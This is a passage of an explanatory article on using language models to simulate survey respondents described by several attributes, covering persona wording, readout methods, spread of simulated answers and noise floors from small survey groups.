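# Simulating the opinions of people described by several attributes at once with language models

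## What it means to simulate a person with several attributes

Silicon sampling is the use of a language model in place of survey respondents. A researcher writes a short description of a person, called a persona, puts it in the model's prompt with a survey question, and asks the model to answer as that person. The researcher can repeat this for many personas, or ask the model for a distribution of answers in a single response, and then compare the results with real people's answers. Each fact in the persona, such as race, party, age, religion or income, is an attribute. Most personas contain several, because one fact is not enough to describe a particular person. A model might match real people well on each attribute alone and still do badly for people who share two or three of them.

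People were simulating voters described by several attributes before language models existed. For John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign, the Simulmatics Corporation divided the American electorate into 480 voter types, one of them "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female". *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (Simmons and Hare, 2023) describes how the firm then simulated elections under different campaign choices, such as a stronger stand on civil rights. The firm took each type's opinions from pooled polls of real people, not from a language model.

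### Where silicon sampling began

The name and the first large test come from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and based each persona on a real respondent to the 2012, 2016 or 2020 round of the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters. For each respondent, they wrote a first-person backstory containing up to ten facts: race or ethnicity, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence (the last two were not available for 2020). The backstory ended in an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name.

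Borrowing the backstories from a survey deals with an obvious difficulty, which is that the people who write the internet are not a cross-section of American voters. Call the vote V and the backstory B. A model's overall vote share is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories,

and the skew of the training text sits partly in P(B), the mix of people. Argyle and colleagues replaced that mix with the one in the ANES. What remains is P(V | B), the vote given the backstory, and here the researchers have to trust the model. Since B is a bundle of up to ten attributes, the method depends from the start on the model getting combinations right.

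Argyle and colleagues called the property they needed algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those within a range of human subpopulations. A model should meet four criteria: readers cannot tell its texts from human ones, they can infer key facts about the persona from its answers, the answers follow naturally from the persona, and the associations between ideas, demographics and behaviour look like those in human data. They set no numerical threshold for any of these and asked instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

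GPT-3 did well by that standard. It put the Republican share of the two-party vote at 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% reported by ANES respondents. The figures were 43.2% and 47.7% for 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% for 2020. When each probability was rounded to a vote, GPT-3 agreed with 85 to 89% of respondents. In a separate study, human judges read lists of words describing Democrats and Republicans, and thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. In a third, GPT-3 predicted a respondent's answer to one of a dozen interview questions from their answers to the others. The strength of association between items, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human figures by 0.026 on average, though differences in opposite directions cancel in such an average.

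Vote choice is fairly easy to predict, however, because it closely follows party. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans in all three years. For independents who leaned to neither party, it was 59%, 62% and 53%, not far from the 50% expected from random guessing.

Later tests are less favourable. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compared whole sets of 100 answers instead of one question at a time. All six models tested left some real respondents without a close simulated counterpart. In the main settings, the models also did worse than a crude baseline that drew each answer independently, using the human totals for that question. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which tested GPT-5.4, also found that the simulated samples diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

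### Groups with one attribute and groups with several

Women are a single-attribute group, and so are Republicans. Republican women are a combination group, which survey researchers call a cell. In their introduction, Argyle and colleagues raise the possibility of studying such combinations, naming "Black immigrants, female Republicans, White males". Although their personas contained up to ten attributes, they scored the results by one attribute at a time, and their table lists men, women, whites, Blacks, churchgoers and people over 60.

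That leaves a gap which no amount of single-attribute accuracy can close. Take a yes-or-no question and four groups of equal size, with invented figures for the share answering yes:

| Group | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Republican women | 50% | 60% |
| Republican men | 70% | 60% |
| Other women | 30% | 20% |
| Other men | 30% | 40% |
| **All Republicans** | 60% | 60% |
| **All non-Republicans** | 30% | 30% |
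| **All women** | 40% | 40% |
| **All men** | 50% | 50% |

The simulation is exactly right for women, men, Republicans and non-Republicans, and ten points wrong for every combination. A single-attribute group's answer is a weighted average of the answers of the combination groups within it, so their errors can cancel. Errors in smaller combination groups are also harder to detect from the average. If a combination group makes up 2% of Republicans, a 50-point error in its simulated answer shifts the figure for Republicans by only one point.

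The ANES results include a real example of this. GPT-3's predictions matched the 2012 vote of 97% of Black respondents, one of the highest figures in the table. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.31. Black respondents voted so heavily for Barack Obama that a simulator that gave them all a Democratic vote would have scored about as well. Argyle and colleagues reasonably warn that kappa is unreliable where almost everyone votes alike. For the same reason, the 97% figure is almost no evidence of how well GPT-3 simulates Black Republicans.

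A simulation can evidently match a population's overall vote even when its personas combine attributes in unrealistic proportions. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Random Silicon Sampling*, apparently without intending to. They gave GPT-3.5 personas with eight attributes but drew each attribute separately from its overall distribution in the 2020 ANES. Conservative personas were therefore about as likely as liberal ones to be Democrats, which is not true of real Americans. Among real respondents, 58.9% chose Joe Biden. Personas copied from those respondents gave 55.6%, while ten runs with the separately drawn personas gave between 56.6% and 58.0%, so all ten were closer to the real figure.

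When Sun and colleagues went on to score ten policy questions, they too reported results by single attribute, for 23 groups. Average divergence from the real answers, where zero is a perfect match, ranged from 0.25 for white respondents to 0.63 for Black respondents.

Studies in this period normally scored models by one attribute at a time. The best-known example is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They collected 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of about 10,000 people in the US run by the Pew Research Center. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups, each defined by one answer to one of twelve questions about attributes such as region, age, religion and income. They first asked the models the questions without a persona, then tried personas for 22 of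 the groups, such as Republicans, Asians or Jews, on 500 questions where groups often disagree.

They worded each persona in three ways and, for every question, kept the version that came closest to the real answers, so the scoring was generous. Even so, most models improved only modestly. They also tended to improve by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had matched worst were still behind. This is good evidence that a persona moves a model's answers somewhat closer to those of the group it describes. But every persona had exactly one attribute, so the test doesn't show how well models simulate someone with two, such as a Jewish Republican.

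### Why the method appeals most for rare groups

Any decent poll includes hundreds of Republicans, so researchers don't need a language model to find out what Republicans think. Polls include far fewer people from groups defined by a combination of attributes. According to *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026), a single wave, or round of questions, of a major US panel contains roughly thirty Black Republicans. A researcher can request a thousand simulated ones in one call to a model.

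Simmons and Hare call the underlying difficulty the sparse cell problem. Each further attribute divides the sample again, so some cells soon have no respondents. For example, Rennard and Xypolopoulos sort people by four age bands, two genders, six racial groups, five income brackets, three party answers, five religions and six levels of education. That makes 21,600 complete combinations, more than twice the number of respondents in the largest Pew wave they studied. Recruiting more people is slow and getting harder, as response rates to telephone surveys are now routinely below 10% even for the most careful pollsters. By comparison, Argyle and colleagues spent $29 on GPT-3 for their entire study of word lists.

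Scarce human data makes simulation attractive but also hard to check. Thirty respondents give only a rough estimate of what their group thinks, so even a perfect simulation would differ from that estimate somewhat. Rennard and Xypolopoulos add that earlier audits either scored one attribute at a time or compared a combined persona only with its combined target. Neither design shows whether a model told that someone is Black and Republican used both facts.

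### Shift, error and distance

We can introduce the vocabulary with one survey question. Pew asked people whether they worry about paying their bills a lot, a little or not at all. The shares of the whole population giving each answer, in that order, were (0.34, 0.40, 0.26). Among people earning $100,000 or more, they were (0.12, 0.43, 0.45).

A group's shift is its distribution minus the population's. For the high earners it is (−0.22, +0.03, +0.19), which means that fewer of them worry a lot and more do not worry at all, compared with the population. (Rennard and Xypolopoulos print the last two figures as +0.02 and +0.20, presumably because they subtracted before rounding.) The entries of a shift sum to zero because each distribution sums to one.

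Total variation distance (TV) summarizes this kind of difference as a single number. It is half the sum of the entries' absolute values, because the sum counts each changed answer twice, once for the old answer and once for the new one. Here TV is ½ × (0.22 + 0.03 + 0.19) = 0.22, so 22% of the high earners would have to change their answers for the group to match the population. TV is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

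Error is the simulated distribution minus the real one for the same group. In GPT-3's simulation of the 2016 election, Donald Trump received 43.2% of the vote, compared with 47.7% in the survey. The error is therefore −0.045 for Trump and +0.045 for Hillary Clinton, which gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0.045.

Shift and error come apart easily. To get a simulated shift, researchers also ask the model to answer as an average American and subtract that distribution from the one for the group. Suppose a model put the average American at (0.44, 0.40, 0.16) on the bills question and high earners at (0.22, 0.43, 0.35). Its shift would be perfect and its answers for high earners would still be off by a TV of 0.10, because it started from the wrong place. In general,

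error for a group = error for the population + (simulated shift − real shift).

Real models get the second part wrong too. On the bills question, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, shifted its answers for high earners in roughly the right direction but 2.5 times as far as the real shift (0.55 instead of 0.22). On worry about losing a job, Hispanic respondents differ from the population by a TV of 0.23, but GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the same answers for them as for the average American.

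A weakness of TV is that it ignores the order of the answers. If every real respondent says "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" both score 1, although the first is closer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore preferred the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps each answer must move along the scale. Their scores are not interchangeable with TV figures.

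### Intersectionality and interaction

Papers on combined personas often call them intersectional, a word that goes back to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Her paper *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) discusses *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a later round of layoffs by seniority. The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", so it missed what had happened to Black women in particular. It found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired white women before 1964, and it recommended folding the race claim into another lawsuit.

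The resemblance to scoring a simulation by one attribute at a time is real, and a second case in the article has a sparse cell, a combination of attributes that few people share. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, the court would not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees. She had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone, and the company employed too few of them to show anything statistically.

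Crenshaw's thesis concerns how institutions treat people. When she writes that "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism", the sum is of harms and legal categories. Statistical interaction is narrower. It is the part of the opinion of a group defined by several attributes that the separate effects of those attributes do not account for. For example, there is little interaction on a question if the difference between Black Republicans and the population is about equal to the difference for Black people plus the difference for Republicans. The further Black Republicans are from that sum, the more interaction there is.

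Discrimination against people with a particular combination of attributes can occur without an interaction in their opinions. Black women could face a layoff rule that spares white women and Black men, and still answer a pollster's question about the economy just as the separate shifts for race and gender would predict. An interaction might also have nothing to do with discrimination. Rennard and Xypolopoulos, who test for interaction across Pew's questions, say that their benchmark neither captures nor contradicts Crenshaw's account.

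## From a persona to a distribution of answers

Suppose a researcher wants to simulate how Black Republican women answer Pew's question about how much they worry about paying their bills, where the options are a lot, a little or not at all. The researcher has to choose how to word a persona with three attributes (race, gender and party) and then choose a readout, the method for getting shares for the three options out of the model. The wording seems to make a modest difference to survey answers, but the simulated group can look unanimous or badly divided depending on the readout.

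### Wording the persona

The plainest format is a list with one line each for race, gender and party. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) uses a list of 31 attributes with an instruction to role-play as a consumer who has them. A second-person description puts the attributes into sentences, such as "You are a Black woman. You are a Republican." *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this format. In the interview format, the prompt contains a short conversation in which an interviewee answers questions about race, gender and party, and the model continues as the interviewee.

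A name can imply some attributes. For example, "Ms. Hernandez" suggests a Hispanic woman. But no surname identifies someone as a Republican, so the prompt would still have to state the party.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared these formats in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*. The prompts they collected from 47 earlier papers varied in two ways. Some told the model who it was, some asked it to think of such a person, and some used an interview. The attributes were given as a name, an ordinary phrase ("a Hispanic woman") or labelled categories ("a person of gender 'female'"). The researchers tested all nine combinations on five open models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B and 7B, and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

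For the survey test, each persona combined one of four racial or ethnic groups with one of two genders, and the models answered 100 Pew questions. The score was the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the real group's. Lower is better, and random answering scored 0.25. With OLMo 2 7B, the best of the five models, the interview format averaged 0.12 when it spelled out the attributes, compared with 0.14 for telling the model directly who it was. Names gave 0.14 with every role format, so they did not help here.

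Lutz and colleagues nevertheless recommend considering names, with caution, mainly because of a different task in which the models wrote self-descriptions. Names and interviews both led to fewer stereotyped words, such as "resilience" for Black personas. When a direct instruction used the explicit phrase, OLMo 2 32B wrote 72% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English, compared with none in the interview format. But the models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

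An improvement of 0.02 is small but useful for simulating surveys. The choice of model mattered much more, since Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B both did worse than random answering. Even within OLMo 2 7B, the average distance ranged from 0.12 for Black personas to 0.16 for white men, a larger difference than between formats. Because the personas specified only race and gender, it is unclear whether an interview is also the best way to convey party or religion.

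### Asking one simulated person at a time

The most common way to get a distribution is to treat the model as a respondent who must choose one option. The researcher sends the same prompt many times, for example 100, in separate conversations and counts the answers. If 55 of them are "a lot", the simulated share for that answer is 0.55.

Repeated answers differ only because the model picks its output partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. If each option is a single letter or number, and the model gives option i a probability of pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T the probability is

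pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T), summed over all options j.

If a model gives the three options probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) at temperature 1, these become (0.91, 0.07, 0.02) at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 the model always chooses the first option. Lowering the temperature therefore makes a simulated group's answers more uniform, whatever real people think.

The tally is also noisy when there are few calls. If the model's underlying probability of giving an answer is 50%, the standard error of the tallied share is 5 percentage points with 100 calls and 16 points with ten. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos used this readout, they had only about ten answers per group and question, and they warn against reusing those results to judge accuracy.

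Its other drawback is the number of calls it needs. Simulating 100 people on 100 questions takes 10,000 calls for a single persona. Researchers can cut this to 100 by putting the whole questionnaire into each call. Earlier answers may then influence later ones, although this also happens with human respondents.

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* tested this shortcut on GPT-5.4 with personas based on 2,012 respondents to the World Values Survey in Singapore. "Slow" sampling sent each question, or small block of questions, in its own call, while "fast" sampling sent all of them at once. Each call still simulated just one person. With 30 runs per persona, the totals were:

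| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 335 hours | 50 hours |
| Tokens (units of text) | 241 million | 88 million |
| Cost | $604 | $302 |

The faster method was no less accurate overall. Its average answers differed from the real ones by 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.40 for slow sampling. Fast sampling was also somewhat better at reproducing which opinions go together. Across pairs of immigration questions, the strength of association correlated with the human figures at 0.42, compared with 0.28 for slow sampling. For ethical questions, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.57. These results are still poor, since resampling the real respondents gave correlations of almost exactly 1, but they give little reason to make separate calls. Even so, 66 of the 75 preprints in the accompanying review used slow sampling and 17 used fast, with eight using both.

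### Reading the probabilities of the options

A researcher can avoid the tally by reading the probabilities directly. The prompt labels the options A, B and C, and the model processes it once. The researcher takes the probability that the next token is each of these letters and rescales the three numbers to sum to one. Santurkar and colleagues used this method, and Argyle and colleagues did something similar with the names of presidential candidates.

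If the model answers without reasoning first, its probabilities for the answer options are the shares that a tally at temperature 1 would approach after very many calls with the same prompt. One call per question therefore gives these shares without sampling noise. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini expose the probabilities, but that GPT-5.5 rejects requests for them and Anthropic's interface does not offer them for any model.

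A model's probability for a letter also may not resemble the share of people who would choose that option. A model might put nearly all its probability on "a little" because that is the best single answer for a group, even if only 45% of the group would give it. This seems to have happened with Llama 3.3 70B. Lutz and colleagues found that it placed a probability above 0.999 on one option in 88% of cases. It identified the majority opinion well, but its distributions were further from the real ones than random answers were.

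### Asking for a thousand people at once

Rennard and Xypolopoulos mainly used a third readout, in which the model estimates the group's answers instead of answering as a member. They told the model that it was an expert demographic researcher and asked it to distribute exactly 1,000 imagined respondents, all matching the persona, over the answer options. For example, a reply of 400, 350 and 250 gives shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

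Asking a model to divide a thousand imagined respondents among the possible answers takes one short call per question and works with any model that can follow the instruction. However, the result is a single estimate by the model rather than a sample of a thousand people, so asking for a million would not make it more precise. The models tended to reply with multiples of 25 or 50. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the same requests to GPT-4o-mini, the distributions from two runs differed by a total variation distance of 0.119 on average, which means about 12% of the answers would have to change for the two to match. Averaging several calls should reduce this noise, at several times the cost.

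The readout also changes the task. A model that is good at describing a group from outside might be bad at answering as one of its members, or the other way round. A result from one readout therefore may not hold for another. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did, however, find that their main result, that models use little more than one of two attributes, held when they changed the readout.

### Why studies disagree about spread

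Some researchers report that simulated people are too much alike, and others that they are too divided. Four studies illustrate the disagreement:

| Study | Readout | Measure of spread | Simulated compared with real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One answer per persona, mostly at temperature 0 | Variance across 978 people | 28% lower |
| Suchecki and Florès | One answer per persona | Variance across 14,000 people | 13% lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 38% lower for GPT-5-mini |
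| *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* | 30 answers per persona at temperature 1 | Standard deviation across 2,012 people | 76 to 77% lower |
| Rennard and Xypolopoulos | 1,000 imagined respondents | Entropy within one group | 0.18 to 0.23 nats higher |

Entropy measures how evenly answers are divided among the options. It is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, in nats, where pᵢ is the share of answers that choose option i. It ranges from 0 when everyone agrees to the natural logarithm of the number of options when the split is even. With three options, the maximum is 1.10.

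The studies do not all measure the same spread. For any set of personas,

variance of all answers = average variance within a persona + variance between the personas' average answers.

Kim and colleagues asked each model each question once per persona, at temperature 0 for every model except GPT-5, which does not allow that setting. At temperature 0, repeating a persona produces the same answer, so the variance within a persona is zero. The spread they found in the other models' answers therefore comes from differences between personas.

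The 28% figure is an average over 20 questions, and it seems to pool the answers of all six models, so it would also include differences between models. Those differences could be large. On a question about the cause of global warming, the standard deviation among real people was 1.28 on a six-point scale. It was 0.11 for Llama 3, which gave almost every persona the same answer, and 1.55 for GPT-5.

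With a thousand imagined respondents, on the other hand, the model can show disagreement within a single persona, but it can also show too much. Suppose the real answers of Black Republican women to the question about bills were (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), which has an entropy of 0.90 nats. Suppose also that a model's estimate for the group is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), and that it assigns those same probabilities to the three answer letters. With the thousand-respondent readout it gives 400, 350 and 250, and the entropy is 1.08, or 0.18 nats too high. Asked for one answer at temperature 0, the same model, with the same estimate, gives "a lot" every time, and the entropy is 0, or 0.90 nats too low.

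The readout may explain the real disagreement in this way, but this is an inference, because neither study compares the spread from both readouts with the spread of real people's answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos come close. They describe the distributions from individual answers and letter probabilities as "peakier" than those from the thousand-respondent counts, as expected if the explanation is right, but they give entropy figures only for the counts.

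The answer options also contribute to the excess entropy. GPT-4o-mini assigned 5.1% of its imagined respondents to "Refused", while only 0.7% of real people refused. Excluding refusals roughly halved the excess entropy, to between 0.09 and 0.13 nats. Kim and colleagues gave their models no option to refuse or say "don't know", so refusals could not add to the spread in their results.

Kim and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 on prompts without personas and found that raising the temperature did virtually nothing to restore the missing variance. A likely reason is that the models already put almost all the probability on one answer, as Llama 3.3 70B did. If an option has a probability of 0.999, sampling at temperature 1 will produce a different answer about once in a thousand calls.

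### When the persona fixes the answer

Real people with the same attributes disagree a great deal. Suchecki and Florès measured how much of this disagreement a simulation reproduces. They drew 500 respondents from each of the 28 countries in the European Social Survey and wrote a persona for each person from their country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 statements about their values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each of the 14,000 people.

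For every question, the researchers used regression to predict the answers from the attributes. They did this separately for the real people and for each model, and tested the predictions on respondents they had held back. They then multiplied the share of variance that the attributes predicted by the total variance, expressed as a fraction of the human total. This puts people and models on the same scale:

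| | Variance the attributes predict | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the model's answer far more tightly than the same facts determine a real person's. Gemini's total variance looks nearly right, but the model exaggerated the differences between personas and left out most of the differences between people with the same attributes. On whether children should learn obedience, the attributes alone produced more variance in either model's answers (1.22) than the total variance in real people's answers.

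The table probably understates the problem for Gemini. Gemini ran at temperature 0, so its answers should depend almost entirely on the prompt. Most of the remaining 0.255 therefore probably comes from persona effects that the regression didn't capture, such as one attribute mattering more when another is present.

GPT-5-mini ran at temperature 1, the only setting it allows, so repeated calls could in principle restore some of the missing disagreement. Suchecki and Florès ran 1,000 of the personas through the questions three times. Two calls with the same persona gave the same answer 70.5% of the time. The variance between calls was 0.098 on the scale above, or 12% of the 0.808 that the attributes leave unexplained among real people. Repeated calls with one persona therefore vary much less than real people who share its attributes.

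Ordinary noise in survey answers would explain part of the gap in predictability between GPT-5-mini and people. People misread questions or choose differently on different days, and a model that left out such noise would look more predictable without misrepresenting anyone's opinions. But Suchecki and Florès calculated that, for the typical question, noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in human answers to close the gap, which is hard to believe of a carefully run survey.

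The models' firmer answers also matched individuals less closely than the predictions of the regression trained on human answers. Gemini's answers correlated with those of the matched respondents at 0.28 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.26, while the regression reached 0.44 from the same attributes.

The simulated Singaporeans had even less spread. Even though GPT-5.4 answered 30 times for each persona at temperature 1, its answers kept only 23 to 24% of the real standard deviation on average. A quarter of the standard deviation corresponds to a sixteenth of the variance. On eight of the 27 questions, including those on theft, bribery and terrorism, the 60,360 simulated responses did not vary at all under either slow or fast sampling. Real respondents also mostly condemned these acts, but not unanimously. The question on homosexuality was the exception among the moral questions, with simulated answers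 keeping about two-thirds of the real standard deviation.

The contents of the personas may explain part of the difference from the European results. The Singapore personas had 14 attributes, such as age, job, religion and ethnicity, but no statements of values, so they gave GPT-5.4 less basis for different answers. This is only a guess, because the questions and models also differed. If it is right, a researcher who describes Black Republican women by those three attributes alone and asks for one answer at a time may get nearly the same answer every time. Giving each simulated woman her own age, job and religion would make the answers vary more, but the European results suggest that too much of the variation would depend on those added details.

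## Checking against survey groups with few respondents

When a survey has few respondents from a group, some of the difference between the simulated and surveyed opinions comes from sampling error in the survey. Researchers can estimate how much, and can also run some checks that need no data on the group.

### How quickly groups shrink

The 15 Pew waves that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents each. In a survey of 5,000, adding their seven attributes one at a time has this effect:

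| Attributes | Possible combinations | Average respondents in each |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 2,500 |
| + race | 12 | 417 |
| + party | 36 | 139 |
| + age | 144 | 35 |
| + religion | 720 | 7 |
| + income | 3,600 | 1.4 |
| + education | 21,600 | 0.2 |

Even these averages overstate the size of some groups, because people are spread unevenly. Race and party alone make 18 combinations, which would average 278 people each, but a wave has only about 30 Black Republicans. If those 30 are split by gender, at least one group will have fewer than 20 people.

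Rennard and Xypolopoulos used a group's answers to a question only if the group had at least 20 respondents. They list 31 single attributes, 405 pairs and 1,355 triples. These totals match the number of possible profiles (with education left out of the triples), so they are upper limits, and many of the triples must have fewer than 20 respondents in a typical wave. For analyses that needed cleaner data, they raised the minimum to 40 or 100.

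*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark built from 20 datasets, tests models on groups in only five of them, all large surveys such as Afrobarometer. The other 15 had too few participants to give reliable distributions for people who share even one attribute.

Requiring at least 20 respondents per group mostly excludes members of minorities. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, sorted 6,475 respondents to the 2020 ANES by sex, race, education and religion. White respondents made up 76% of the sample. There were 72 Buddhists, 46 Muslims and 40 Hindus, so Hindu men and Hindu women could both reach 20 only if the split was exactly even. The four attributes allow 660 combinations, excluding a catch-all religious category that had no respondents. The survey had at least one person in 395 of them, about 16 on average, and nobody in the other 265. A test with a 20-respondent minimum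 therefore covers most kinds of white Protestants but provides almost no information about Muslims with a particular level of education.

Survey organisations can recruit more of the people they need. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, for example, oversamples people aged 60 and over, people in poverty, and Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. For groups that are stigmatised or hard to reach, researchers may instead use respondent-driven sampling, in which participants recruit people they know. Wu and Stephenson (2023), in *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data*, point out that with this method nobody knows each person's chance of being selected, so researchers have to estimate it.

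### How far off a perfect simulator would look

The noise floor is the expected total variation distance (TV) between a group's true distribution of answers and the distribution from a survey of only n of its members. A perfect simulator would give the true distribution, so its expected TV from the survey would equal the noise floor.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos derive it as follows. Let pᵢ be the true share of the group that would choose option i. In random samples of n people, the observed share varies around pᵢ with a standard deviation of √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n). If this variation follows a normal distribution, its average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences, so

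expected TV ≈ ½ · √(2/(πn)) · Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

The errors for different options are linked, since an excess of one answer means a shortage of others. This doesn't matter here because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the errors are linked.

Take a question with four equally likely options and 20 respondents. Each share has a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75/20) = 0.097 and an average absolute error of 0.077. Four of these, halved, give 0.15. A perfect simulator would thus appear to get 15% of the answers wrong. The floor for other cases is:

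| Respondents | Two equal options | Four equal options | Ten equal options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Halving the noise floor takes four times as many respondents. The floor is also lower when more of the group agree. If 85% choose one of four options and 5% choose each of the others, the floor with 20 respondents is 0.09 instead of 0.15. The normal approximation is least reliable for small samples, but in simulations it stayed within 4% of the exact value with as few as 20 respondents, and its errors were slight overestimates.

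These numbers are large compared with the differences a simulation is supposed to reproduce. Even if Black Republicans answered Pew's question about paying bills exactly as the whole population does, a survey with 30 of them would still show a TV of about 0.10 from the population. The real shifts of single-attribute groups in the Pew data average between 0.04 for gender and 0.09 for religion.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) uses the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, to compare national results with small polls. Across 36 questions and 20 groups, the result for all respondents estimated a group's opinion as well as a poll of 36 members of that group. On average, the national result is therefore a better estimate of a group's opinion than a sample of 20 or 30 of its members. Most combination groups probably differ more from the population, so a smaller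 sample would match the national result for them, but the comparison shows that 20 respondents are a weak target for checking a simulation.

Subtracting the whole floor from a model's measured TV can make the model look better than it is. If a model is 30 points too high on one option, for example, sampling noise is about as likely to shrink that gap as to widen it, so the average distance hardly changes. Squared distances are easier to correct. The expected value of Σ(observed share − comparison share)² is the true squared distance plus Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, and a researcher can estimate the extra term and subtract it. If the comparison shares also come from a sample, they add a similar term. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used squared distances when they compared real groups of different sizes.

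Small samples also make groups look more united than they are, since a group with one respondent shows no disagreement. Li and colleagues calculated the chance that two answers about abortion, drawn at random from a group's real distribution, would match. This chance averaged 0.70 when all 395 groups were weighted equally, but 0.44 when they were weighted by size. In 40% of the groups, more than 95% of people appeared to hold the same opinion, and many of those groups must have had only a few respondents. A researcher who assumes this agreement is real will underestimate how much people disagree, and may then miss that a model's answers are too uniform.

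The standard correction for entropy, the measure of how evenly answers are divided, adds (K − 1)/(2n) to the human figure, where K is the number of options and n is the number of respondents. With four options and 20 people, that is 0.075 nats. Rennard and Xypolopoulos applied this correction before concluding that simulated groups were too divided, so tiny samples do not explain that result.

### Splitting the real respondents in half

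The formula treats respondents as a simple random sample, but sampling in real surveys is more complicated, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos also measured the noise directly. They randomly split each group's respondents into two halves and calculated the TV between the halves' answers. Both halves come from the same group, so any difference is noise. They used only groups of at least 40 people, so that each half had at least 20. The average distance was 0.079 for groups defined by one attribute, 0.120 for two and 0.147 for three.

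The distance between two halves is twice the noise floor for the full group. Halving the group multiplies the noise by √2, and comparing two noisy samples with each other, instead of one with the truth, multiplies it by √2 again. The noise floors for the full groups are therefore about 0.040, 0.060 and 0.074.

GPT-4o-mini's average errors were 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269 for one, two and three attributes. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compare these with the distances between halves and describe the errors as 1.8 to 2.7 times the floor. They rightly call this comparison conservative, since the errors are about four to five times the floors for full groups. That second ratio overstates the gap a little, because the model's errors include groups of 20 to 39 people, which are noisier than the groups in the split-half check. Either way, noise cannot explain most of the error.

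However, noise could explain much of the increase in error from one attribute to three, because the noise floor also rises. The rise in raw error is therefore poor evidence that longer descriptions are harder for models to simulate. The same caution applies to claims that unusual combinations of attributes are harder to simulate, because these combinations also have the fewest respondents.

In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model agreed with half of a survey's respondents more closely than the other half did, although researchers sometimes treat agreement between halves as the best that any model could do. The study repeatedly split the respondents in half and checked how similarly the two halves ranked the questions. The rankings correlated at 0.98 when based on the average answer, but at only 0.35 when based on the gap between ideological groups. For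 that gap, the ranking from a model trained further on data from an earlier survey correlated at 0.47 with the ranking from a half-sample.

The model scored higher than the human figure because its prediction had no sampling noise of its own. If two halves correlate at r, a perfect prediction should correlate with one half at about √r, which here is 0.59. The model's 0.47 is therefore respectable but leaves some room for improvement. The example also shows that a survey can measure average answers very precisely while measuring differences between groups badly.

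### Weights and effective sample size

Some people are more likely than others to be selected for a survey or to respond to it. Survey organisations correct for this by giving each respondent a weight. If young men respond half as often as expected, each one who responds might count twice. Wu and Stephenson warn that ignoring a survey's design can substantially bias an analysis. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used Pew's weights for their main results.

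Weights reduce bias but usually add noise, because a few heavily weighted people can dominate a small group. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

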